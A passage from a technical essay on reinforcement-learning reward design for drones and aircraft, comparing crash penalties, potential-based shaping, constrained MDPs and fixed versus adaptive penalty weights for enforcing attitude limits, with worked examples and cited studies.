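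Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reduce the problem to four states. From the start, an unsafe end state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. If each step costs 1 and the unsafe state carries no extra charge, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state. The charge for entering it has to exceed 2 before the goal becomes the better choice. For larger problems without discounting, they prove that the best policy is as safe as possible when the charge exceeds

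(r_max − r_min) × D/C.

Here D is the longest expected time to reach any end state. C is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, and is not the penalty C from the previous formula. The more the outcome depends on wind or other chance events, the smaller C is and the larger the penalty has to be.

The team also varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a simulated grid with a lava square, where random moves replaced a quarter of all moves chosen. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. They propose estimating the penalty during training, a form of the adaptive weights discussed later.

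*Counter a Drone in a Complex Neighborhood Area by Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward like this to train a simulated drone to chase another. The chaser loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for a catch and loses 100 if it hits an obstacle or leaves the permitted area. Before discounting, a catch scores higher than an immediate crash if it takes fewer than about 200 steps. But a policy that has not learned to catch the target loses less by crashing immediately than by searching for more than 100 steps.

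### What deters a racing drone from crashing?

Rewards in drone racing are mostly positive, so the future reward lost in a crash can far exceed the explicit penalty. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained controllers to race on tracks they had never seen. One version receives the drone's exact state and the other relies mainly on camera images. Their reward follows a design by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, in which a crash incurs a penalty and ends the episode. Their reward has no term for roll, pitch or tilt.

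The table compares the weights with those of two other racing drones, the one in *Dream to Fly* (2025) and the one trained by Verraest and colleagues.

| Controller | Charge for a crash | Reward for a gate | Reward per metre of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, exact state | 4 | up to 1 | 1.0 |
| Green and colleagues, camera | 4 | up to 4 | up to 0.8 |
| *Dream to Fly* | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
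| Verraest and colleagues | none | up to 30 | 5.0 |

In the first three rows, the reward for 4 or 5 metres of progress offsets the penalty for a crash. A crashed drone also gets no further reward, so it loses more than the penalty. The penalty alone seems far too small for an accident that would often destroy a real drone.

To estimate that loss, suppose the gates are 5 metres apart, the drone passes one every 0.6 seconds, and the controller runs at 50 steps a second with a discount factor of 0.99. These figures are illustrative, not the team's. The exact-state controller earns about 6 per gate, or 0.2 per step, so its future reward is worth about 20. A crash therefore reduces its total reward by about 24, and the explicit penalty accounts for a sixth of that. For the camera version, the penalty's share is about 13 percent. With a discount factor of 0.999, future reward is worth about 200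 and the penalty's share falls to 2 percent.

According to the formula for risky manoeuvres, the penalty matters little here. A tighter line that saves three steps brings all later rewards forward, which is worth about 0.6. With A = 20, G = 20.6 and P = 4, the tighter line is worth taking if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 2.4 percentage points. With no penalty, the threshold would be 2.9 percentage points.

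Verraest and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They dropped the penalty for hitting a gate because it hindered learning and was redundant, since the drone already lost reward when the episode ended. Their drone later flew inverted loops and a split-S in the real world, at up to 21 metres per second.

Their training also included an attitude limit enforced only by termination. Within half a metre of the ground, an episode ended if roll or pitch exceeded 60° or the drone descended faster than 1 metre per second. Above that height, attitude was unrestricted. The drone learned to climb before accelerating towards the first gate.

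Another advantage of lost future reward over a fixed penalty is that it grows with the task reward. If the designer doubles the reward for progress and gates, the policy loses twice as much by crashing. This may help explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who varied the weight on progress and tested the resulting policies on 100 random tracks. Over a wide range, higher weights gave faster laps while the success rate stayed fairly stable. In the split-S example, by contrast, doubling the penalty for delay was enough to make violating the limit more rewarding than obeying it.

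Some teams add a penalty to the reward lost when an episode ends. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that they trained Swift, the drone that beat human champions in 2023, with a crash penalty of 5 as well as termination. Lost reward deters only events that end the episode. A drone that rolls inverted and recovers keeps its whole future reward, so a designer who objects to inversion itself has to penalize it or terminate the flight.

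### Penalties that cancel out

One popular way of adding terms to a reward cannot enforce a limit, however heavily those terms are weighted. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards the goal, a practice known as reward shaping, but this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point because it received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away.

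Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a flight through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

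The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero in a long flight. If the flight ends, the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the flight began. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

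A penalty of this kind can't enforce an attitude limit, because later rewards cancel it. Let the potential be −5 when the aircraft is inverted and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. Rolling inverted then gives a penalty of 4.95, but each further step inverted gives a reward of 0.05, and rolling upright again gives 5. If the aircraft stays inverted for 3 seconds at 50 steps a second, the small rewards add up to 3.84 after discounting and the final one is worth 1.11, which together cancel the 4.95. Multiplying the potential by a thousand multiplies both the penalty and these rewards by a thousand. Crashing while inverted also gives the final reward of 5, because the potential rises from −5 to 0 when the episode ends.

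If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, flights that end inverted do score lower. But this is an ordinary penalty on the final state, which an aircraft can avoid by rolling upright before the flight ends.

Potential-based terms can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they affect a learner's updates in the same way as different starting values for its estimates of future reward. A low potential for inverted flight therefore acts like an initial guess that inversion is bad, which later experience can overturn. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning uses direct reward terms, which lack the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This is an advantage for a safety penalty, which is meant to change the best policy.

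The progress reward in drone racing comes close to the potential-based form. If d is the distance to the next gate before a step and d′ the distance after it, the reward is d − d′. Taking −d as the potential, this equals

F − (1 − γ)d′.

Between one gate and the next, the first part cancels out along any path. This leaves a small penalty at each step for the remaining distance, so the drone gets more reward by arriving sooner, regardless of its attitude.

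## Can a fixed penalty weight do the work of a limit?

A limit specifies how much flight at unsafe attitudes the designer will accept. Raising a penalty weight, which determines how much reward the controller loses for unsafe attitudes, usually reduces such flight, but the designer does not know in advance how much will remain.

Researchers who want to state the amount directly use a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the learning problem described so far, in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) define it in *CSPO*, adds a cost at each step, which the designer counts separately from the reward, and a budget d for the total. The problem is then to

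maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the average return of policy π over many flights and C(π) is its average total cost. For an attitude limit, the cost could be 1 at each step past 60° of roll and 0 at every other step.

The Lagrangian combines the two quantities in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ cannot be negative. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy with the highest L also does best under the reward r − λ × cost. This is the penalised reward of the earlier sections, with λ as the penalty weight. A fixed weight can therefore replace the budget only if, for some λ, the best policy under the penalised reward is also the best policy within the budget.

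### What does "within 60°" allow?

The answer depends on what the designer means by the limit. "Stay within 60°" has at least three readings:

| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average budget | The average time past 60° is at most d |
| Risk per flight | The chance that a flight ever passes 60° is at most δ |
| Absolute limit | No flight ever passes 60° |

Suppose gusts push an aircraft past its 60° limit with an independent chance of 0.1 percent in each second. It then spends about 0.1 percent of its time past the limit, well within an average budget of 1 percent. But the chance of completing an hour-long flight without a violation is 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or 2.7 percent, so about 97 percent of such flights contain at least one. To reduce that to 5 percent, the chance per second would have to fall to about 0.0014 percent, roughly one-seventieth of the original.

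An average also doesn't show when the violations happen. A policy that is safe 99 percent of the time might be unsafe on every landing. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the chance of leaving the safe region with a condition on the average over time. Meeting that condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so the method tightens the condition by a margin.

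A tight enough budget for the average number of violations does limit the risk per flight, because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. For an hour-long flight checked once a second, an average of at most 0.05 violations per flight guarantees a risk of at most 5 percent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a budget of this kind, but points out that meeting the budget is not equivalent to meeting the risk limit. If one flight in a hundred spends ten seconds past the attitude limit and the rest spend none, the average is 0.1 violations, twice the budget, although only 1 percent of flights break the limit. The team therefore extended a training method to handle the probability itself, and used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions.

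The average budget is still the usual choice, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests a practical reason. A total cost is a sum over steps, like a return, so existing algorithms can compute how to change the policy to reduce it. Formulas for doing the same with the chance of any violation were not readily available.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a condition that requires the total cost of a flight to stay within a threshold with probability 1. The absolute limit is the strictest case of this condition, in which the threshold is zero and no violation is allowed.

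### Two manoeuvres and a 5 percent budget

Suppose an aircraft can complete its task with one of two manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A earns a reward of 10 and keeps the aircraft inverted for 10 percent of the flight. Manoeuvre B earns a reward of 6 and never inverts it. The designer will let the aircraft be inverted for 5 percent of the time on average.

With a penalty weight w on the share of the flight spent inverted, A scores 10 − 0.1w and B scores 6. The scores are equal at w = 40.

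| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice | Time inverted | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 6 | A | 10% | 10 |
| 39 | 6.1 | 6 | A | 10% | 10 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 6 | any mixture | 0–10% | 6–10 |
| 41 | 5.9 | 6 | B | 0% | 6 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 6 | B | 0% | 6 |

The best policy within the budget is to fly A on half the flights and B on the other half, which averages a reward of 8 and 5 percent inverted. No weight leads the learner to this mixture. Below 40 the learner always flies A and uses twice the budget, and above 40 it always flies B and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 40 every mixture has the same score, so the score does not favor equal shares.

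The mixture may not be what the designer wanted either. Half the flights go inverted, each for twice the budgeted share of its time. If the designer meant that at most 5 percent of flights may go inverted, the best policy uses A on one flight in twenty and earns 6.2. If the designer meant that none may, the best policy is to always use B, which any weight above 40 produces. In this example, a fixed weight can enforce a complete ban on inverted flight but cannot use a partial allowance.

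Partial allowances cause trouble in general because the best policy may have to choose actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that makes no random choices, whereas a problem with a budget may not. When every best policy within the budget is random, even the right multiplier can only make such a policy tie with others that exceed the budget or leave some of it unused. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, but only an equal mixture is safe once the opponent can adapt.

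In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove the broader result that rewards depending only on the current state and action cannot express every goal in a class that includes constrained problems.

### A theorem that seems to say otherwise

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a theorem that at first seems to contradict these examples. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A policy that keeps to the budget has a Lagrangian at least as high as its return, so D(λ) is an upper bound on the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and that best return. The theorem states that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to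 spare.

For the two manoeuvres,

D(λ) = 10 − 0.05λ for λ up to 40, and 6 + 0.05λ beyond.

The minimum value, reached at λ = 40, is 8. This equals the average reward of the equal mixture, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. But the theorem concerns only the value and does not identify the policy that achieves it, and at λ = 40 all mixtures tie.

The proof shows where the ties come from. Let P(b) be the best average reward under a budget b. If one policy is best for a small budget and another for a large one, some third policy has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. The graph of P therefore never falls below the straight line between two of its points, which is enough to close the gap. The right multiplier is the slope of P at the chosen budget, which is the extra reward per unit of extra unsafe time.

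With the budget as a fraction of the flight, the two manoeuvres give

P(b) = 6 + 40b for b between 0 and 0.1.

This is a straight line with a slope of 40 throughout, so the same weight corresponds to every budget from 0 to 10 percent. Now suppose the aircraft can also fly a range of manoeuvres in between, with

P(b) = 6 + 80b − 400b².

Each extra moment inverted now adds less reward than the one before. The slope is 40 only at b = 0.05, so a weight of 40 leads to exactly 5 percent inverted flight and a reward of 9. A weight of 44 would give 4.5 percent. A fixed weight can therefore enforce a budget when the trade-off curves this way, provided the designer can find the slope.

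*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that ties also arise in a simple task without unusual rewards. An agent moves between a centre, R0, and two sites, R1 and R2. From the centre it must go to one of the sites, and from either site it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time at each of the three locations.

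A weighted reward gives the agent 1 for each step at the centre, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. Constants aside, there are four cases to consider:

| Weights | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the centre at every chance | Half the time is left for the two sites, which need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay at R1 | No time at R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay at R2 | No time at R1 |
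| Both equal to 1 | Any policy | All policies tie |

The duality gap is zero here too. With both weights at 1, the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is. Subtracting the two required thirds leaves 1/3, which is also the largest share of time it can spend at the centre while meeting both requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that the best constrained policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the right weights. In this task every policy maximises it, so finding a good one is as hard as the original problem.

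An agent with a memory could also spend a third of its time in each place without choosing at random, by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide such a memory by letting the weights keep changing while the agent operates, so that a place it has neglected gradually becomes more valuable.

The zero gap also depends on having a single, fixed model of how the vehicle responds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy has to perform well in the worst case. The gap in that example is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants one guarantee to cover many wind conditions or payloads may therefore find that no penalty weight gives even the same optimal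 value as the limit.

### When no weight lands on the limit

Mixing policies closes the gap, so the gap can reappear if the designer rules out mixtures. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They write about deep learning in general, where training usually has to produce one network rather than a mixture of several.

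Their main example has a single number x between 0 and 90°. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = 30°, where cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty weight c, the quantity to minimise becomes

cos x + c sin x.

For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = 90°, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1, both ends are minima. No weight puts the minimum at the correct answer, 30°, or anywhere else between the ends. The Lagrange multiplier at 30° is 0.58, but using it as the weight puts the minimum at 90°.

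This happens because the graph of the sum bends downward throughout the range, whatever the weight, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. Setting x to 0 half the time and 90° the other half would make sin x and cos x both average 0.5, which for cos x is better than 0.87. That mixture closes the duality gap, just as it did for the two manoeuvres. But it breaks the limit half the time, so it doesn't help someone who needs sin x to stay below 0.5 every time.

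Similarly, in the turn east, the best of the three banks jumped from 75° straight to 60° as the fixed penalty for each step past 60° rose, and 61° was never the best. The jump happened to land on the limit. If the designer had been willing to accept a bank slightly over the limit, no value of the fixed penalty would have produced it.

### Tuning and accountability

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value between the two. They needed seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, with the network using 50.5 percent of its connections.

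In a second test, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50 and 54 percent, and the other six pushed it to 75 percent or more. Of those six, the weight that came closest to the 70 percent target cut accuracy to 74 percent, while a method that adjusted the weight during training met the target with 84 percent accuracy. The adjusted weight settled at 1.83, between the tested values of 1 and 2.15, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. This test is therefore evidence that good weights are hard to find, whereas the cosine example proves that sometimes none exists.

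A weight that works for one aircraft may also fail for another, because the right weight depends on the scale of the task reward and the manoeuvres available, as the split-S showed. A 60° limit means the same thing whatever the aircraft, task reward or manoeuvre.

Ramirez and colleagues are also concerned about accountability. If a specification allows 60° of roll, anyone can check a flight log against it, and raising the figure to 65° is a visible decision. An outsider can't interpret a penalty weight in this way. In the two-manoeuvre case, lowering the weight from 41 to 39 looks like routine tuning, but it makes an aircraft that never flew inverted do so on every flight. If the team reports only the task reward, the change looks like an improvement from 6 to 10.

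Some difficulties of this kind remain in a constrained problem. The blog post on the reward hypothesis notes that when policies choose at random, it is hard to explain their behavior or hold anyone accountable for it, and gives autonomous driving as an example. An operator would struggle to defend an aircraft that chooses at random whether to fly inverted, even if its long-run average is exactly as specified. Excluding random choices makes the problem computationally harder, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast method for all cases is known.

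### Where a fixed penalty is enough

Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed penalties only as a way to enforce requirements, and agree that a penalty is often the better choice for a preference. The interceptor described earlier loses a little reward when its target drifts from the centre of the camera image. A hard limit on that drift would impose a cutoff that isn't part of the task.

Fixed penalties are also simple to use, because the designer adds a term to the reward and leaves the rest of the training software unchanged. Constrained methods have more parts that can go wrong, and their weights may oscillate instead of settling. Moderate tuning of a fixed penalty is often enough for an acceptable result, and the interceptor flew against real targets after training with a fixed penalty on angle of attack. Ramirez and colleagues accept both points but argue that an acceptable trade-off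 is not the same as meeting a requirement. They also concede that a constraint met in training may be violated under new conditions, although a penalty has the same weakness.

Some penalties can reproduce a budget exactly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget:

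κ × max(0, average cost − budget).

They prove that this gives the same solutions as the constrained problem once the weight κ is large enough compared with the largest Lagrange multiplier. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. If the aircraft flies A on a share p of its flights, the objective becomes

6 + 4p − κ × max(0, 0.1p − 0.05).

With κ = 50, flying only B scores 6, the equal mixture scores 8 and flying only A scores 7.5. The equal mixture is now the best choice, as it is for every κ above 40, so the designer no longer needs to find one precise value.

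If the designer squares the excess, the best policy always goes slightly over the budget, by 20/κ in this example. The aircraft is inverted for 7 percent of the time at κ = 1,000 and 5.2 percent at κ = 10,000, and only an infinite weight would reduce this to 5 percent. The same applies to a squared penalty on roll that starts at 60°. The gain from a faster turn grows in proportion to the extra bank, while the penalty at first grows more slowly, so the best turn overshoots a little at any finite weight. A penalty that rises in a straight line from 60° can keep the roll at the limit if it is steep enough.

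However, a designer cannot subtract Zhang and colleagues' penalty from the reward at each step, because the excess over an average budget depends on many flights together. The team instead builds the penalty into the training objective and estimates the average cost from a batch of recent flights. A very large κ magnifies the errors in that estimate, so the weight must exceed an unknown multiplier, but not by too much. The budget still limits only an average, and the best policy in the example still flies inverted half the time.

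To control single flights, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, let the policy observe how much unsafe time it has already used. The reward is unchanged until a flight exceeds its budget, at which point the penalty covers all the unsafe time so far and any that follows. They prove that the share of flights over budget is at most α if the weight is at least

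(best return with no limit − best return with no flight over budget)/(α × budget).

For the two manoeuvres and a risk of 5 percent, this gives (10 − 6)/(0.05 × 0.05), or 1,600. A weight just above 40 would be enough here, so the guarantee can require a far larger weight than necessary. A policy that could break off manoeuvre A partway could also use its allowed 5 percent of unsafe time and then roll upright, but it could not do this reliably without a record of that time.

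A fixed penalty can also enforce an absolute limit exactly. *Safe Value Functions* proved that a large enough finite penalty keeps the best policy safe, and it also explains why this case is easier than a partial allowance. The states from which a suitable controller can avoid failure for ever form an invariant set, and forbidding failure means removing every action that leaves this set. This leaves an ordinary problem with one reward, so the best policy needs no random choices, and the penalty only has to make leaving the set worse than staying.

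The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. In gusts strong enough to roll the aircraft past 60° whatever the controller does, no policy satisfies an absolute limit, so the designer has to accept some risk. This brings back a partial allowance, which a fixed weight may not be able to meet. The proof also assumes that the learner can set the value of each state independently. A neural network cannot do this, because adjusting its estimate for one state changes its estimates for others. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty is still enough when the learner is a neural network.

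## Why can training still produce a controller that breaks the limit?

Even when the penalty makes a safe policy the best one, training may not find it. The learning algorithm works from a limited number of flights and uses a neural network to estimate the outcomes it has not observed. Too few flights or poor estimates can produce a controller that breaks the limit, even though it would get more reward by staying within it.

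### Few flights carry the penalty

Suppose the policy for the turn east has improved until it crosses 60° of roll in one flight in 1,000, and each crossing lowers the return by 30. The average penalty is then 0.03 per flight. If each training update uses 100 flights, about 90 percent of updates contain no crossing and carry no information about the penalty. In an update with one crossing, the average penalty is 0.3 per flight, ten times the true value. These errors average out over many updates, but PPO clips each update, so a rare large correction may not make up for many small steps towards faster, steeper turns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rarity of catastrophic violations as one reason why safety is more than another reward term.

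The problem is also hard to see in the average return. A loss of 0.03 is less than a thousandth of the −36 that a good turn returns. Training runs ordinarily differ by more than that because of the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the flights it practises on. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained controllers from three seeds and found that their performance differed by only a few percent. In the turn east, a crossing in one flight in 28 could go unnoticed within a 3 percent difference in return.

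### A blurred boundary

A neural network tends to smooth a sudden drop in value into a gradual one. Suppose the true value of a state falls by 10 at the 60° roll limit, but the network spreads the fall evenly between 55° and 65°. Its estimate is then 4 too low at 59° and 4 too high at 61°, so rolling from 59° to 61° appears to lose 2 instead of 10. If the extra bank earns 3 in task reward, crossing the limit appears to gain 1 when it actually loses 7.

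This error particularly affects SAC because it trains its policy directly on its value estimates. PPO also uses the rewards from recent flights, but poor estimates still make its updates less reliable. More samples from both sides of 60° would sharpen the slope, but a policy that mostly stays within the limit produces few beyond it.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that bad value estimates can ruin a policy even when the reward is unchanged, though it did not test a sharp boundary. Their policy for getting a fallen quadrotor back into the air uses only onboard sensors, but during training the network that estimates value also receives the drone's exact position and speed and the random forces acting on it. The policy succeeded in 95.0 percent of 5,000 simulated attempts. When the team gave the value network only the sensor readings and the same design as the policy network, success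 fell to 7.0 percent. Changing only the design gave 89.3 percent, so most of the loss came from the missing information.

### Clipped and rescaled penalties

Designers often cap or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which can undo a carefully chosen penalty. *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward that always lies between −1 and 0. If a designer added a penalty of 30 for crossing an attitude limit and capped the total to that range, the learner would receive −1, the same as for a large tracking error.

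Rescaling violations can also make small ones count for too little. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trains a controller to catch and steady a tumbling object under many limits with different units. The method divides each violation by a running average of the largest recent violations of the same limit, so the designer doesn't have to tune each limit separately. But if some flights in every batch exceeded a 60° roll limit by 100°, an excess of 2° would count as only 2 percent of a full violation. The small excess would regain its weight only once the large violations had disappeared.

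### When a heavy penalty stops the learner from trying

A penalty can also be so large that the policy stops attempting the task before it has learned to do it. In the turn east, flying north for ever returns −50, while finishing the turn at 59° returns about −36. Suppose crossing 60° ends the flight with a single penalty. With a penalty of 30, attempting the turn returns more on average than flying north, however often the attempt fails. With a penalty of 100, it returns more only if the policy crosses the limit in fewer than about 32 percent of its attempts, and with a penalty of 1,000, only if it does so in fewer than 2.4 percent.

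A completed turn scores highest under all three penalties. But an untrained policy may cross the limit in most attempts, so under the heavier penalties it first learns not to bank. Without practice at banking, it can't learn to turn without crossing the limit.

Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a penalty on abrupt stick commands in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*. A higher weight made the commands smoother, but too high a weight caused the policy "to not act at all". In the re-entry study described earlier, heavier weights on control effort also delayed or prevented learning.

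### No practice beyond the limit

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) ended an episode early when the tracking error grew too large, partly to avoid spending training time on states from which the drone could not recover.

If every training episode ends at 60° of roll, the policy never learns what to do beyond that angle. The network will still output a command at 80°, as it does for any input, but no reward has shaped that command. A gust that rolls the aircraft to 80° leaves it with a controller that is essentially untrained at that angle. A penalty that grows with the angle does not help, because the episode ends before the policy can learn that rolling back reduces the penalty.

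Van Hamersveld and colleagues started each of their interceptor's training flights close to steady flight and ended it if the angle of attack passed 60°. Because their simulator did not model flight after a stall, they trained the policy to avoid stalls rather than recover from them. This is a reasonable choice for a cheap aircraft that flies one mission, but the policy was not trained on realistic recoveries.

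Some states within the limit are irrecoverable, meaning that no control input can keep the aircraft from crossing it. An aircraft at 55° of roll with a roll rate of 200° per second would pass 60° in 0.025 seconds, probably too soon for its control surfaces to stop it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) trains the policy to keep flights within the limits from a sample of starting states, so what the policy learns depends on which states the designer includes.

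*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a softer form of termination. Each step past a limit multiplies the current reward and the weight of all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. The simulated flight can continue, so the policy can still learn to recover. If δ stays at 0.01 during a recovery of 50 steps, later rewards keep 61 percent of their weight. At 0.05 they keep 8 percent, which gives the policy a strong incentive to recover quickly. For a hard limit, δ can reach 1, which removes all later reward.

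### Training from spins and upsets

Designers can also start training flights in the dangerous states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* does this with a simulated F-18 research aircraft. The aircraft starts in a flat spin, falling almost vertically at a 71° angle of attack and turning at 84° per second. It spins for 30 seconds before the learned controller takes over.

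The reward has two phases. While the aircraft rotates faster than about 10° per second, the controller loses reward for rotation about any axis. Once the rotation is slower, it also loses reward for errors in angle of attack, and earns bonuses for coming within 1° of the target angle of attack, sideslip and bank. Failure ends the flight with a penalty of 1,000. A whole flight can earn 30,000 over 20,000 steps, or about 1.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future reward at any moment is worth only about 150, which is less than the penalty.

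After 6,000 training flights, the controller stopped the spin and settled at the target angle of attack, losing about 4,000 feet from a starting height of 8,500. According to the abstract, the controller also handles starting states it was not trained on, but the plots show only one spin, which is weak evidence that it can handle others.

Demir and colleagues trained a recovery system for a jet trainer from starting states across the full range of possible upsets. Once the pilot activates the system, the policy must bring both roll and flight path back to level. Early versions often exposed the pilot to negative g, the upward pull felt when an aircraft pushes its nose down sharply. The team therefore ended any training flight that went below −2 g.

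The policy learned to recover from a steep climb by rolling towards inverted, levelling the flight path, and then rolling upright. Pulling the nose towards the horizon while inverted presses the pilot into the seat, whereas pushing the nose down while upright would lift the pilot out of the seat. A termination limit at 60° of roll would have prevented the policy from finding this manoeuvre.

The team published two simulated comparisons with a conventional controller:

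| Starting state | Time to level the wings, learned / conventional | Time to level the flight path, learned / conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 100° of roll, climbing at 45° | 6 s / 8 s | 8 s / not fully levelled |
| 30° of roll, climbing at 60° | 8 s / 12 s | 10 s / not fully levelled |

Experts from the aircraft's manufacturer also preferred the learned controller's recoveries, but two published cases are too few to show how often it fails across the full range of upsets.

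Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested recovery on a real drone. In each set of ten trials, five started upright on the ground and five upside down. The drone recovered in all ten trials without disturbances, and in eight of ten with either wind or extra weight. These trials required motors that can reverse their thrust, so training from inverted states would not give an ordinary quadrotor the same ability.

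### Lessons from 2019 to 2021

Earlier work on attitude control shows that the result can depend heavily on the reward, the starting states and the simulator. Mysore and colleagues built on Neuroflight, a Boston University system for training drone controllers in simulation. Of dozens of agents trained with Neuroflight, only one was controllable on the real drone.

Mysore and colleagues blame the reward, which added five terms on very different scales. The weights were 1 for a change in tracking error, 100 for abrupt motor commands, and a billion for each of two kinds of improper motor use. Small changes to the network or simulator could make training fail.

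They replaced this sum with the geometric mean of three scores between 0 and 1, for accurate tracking, smooth commands and moderate thrust. Every agent they then trained could fly the real drone, and training took 50 minutes instead of nearly 9 hours. They had also changed the network's inputs and the commands used in training, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. Training for longer gave better results in simulation but often worse ones in real flight, probably because the agents adapted too closely to the simulator.

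Bernini and colleagues trained simulated quadcopter controllers with four algorithms, 20 network designs and three choices of input, and saved each one at 30 stages of training. Only 9 of about 5,000 controllers met the requirements for following commanded rotation rates. That count includes poor designs and early stages of training, so it doesn't measure how often a good method fails. But it does show that a controller can earn a good average reward and still fail a strict test.

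Bernini and colleagues also took controllers trained in normal conditions and tested them with one motor reduced to as little as 80 percent of its power. The best of these settled close enough to its target in 82 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for the best controller trained with such failures. In wind gusts, the figures were 97 percent for normal training and 90 percent for training with gusts. They credit the wide range of starting states in normal training, which already included many of the states that failures and gusts produce. Adding a disturbance to training may therefore not make a controller more robust to it.

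In their first study (2019), Bøhn and colleagues trained their fixed-wing controller in still air. In severe simulated turbulence, it reached its roll target in every test, but on average it first overshot the target by 122 percent of the starting error, compared with 21 percent in still air. The tests started 20° to 30° from the target, so the typical overshoot was about 24° to 37°. With a target of 40°, an overshoot of that size would have taken the aircraft past 60° in a test that counted as a success.

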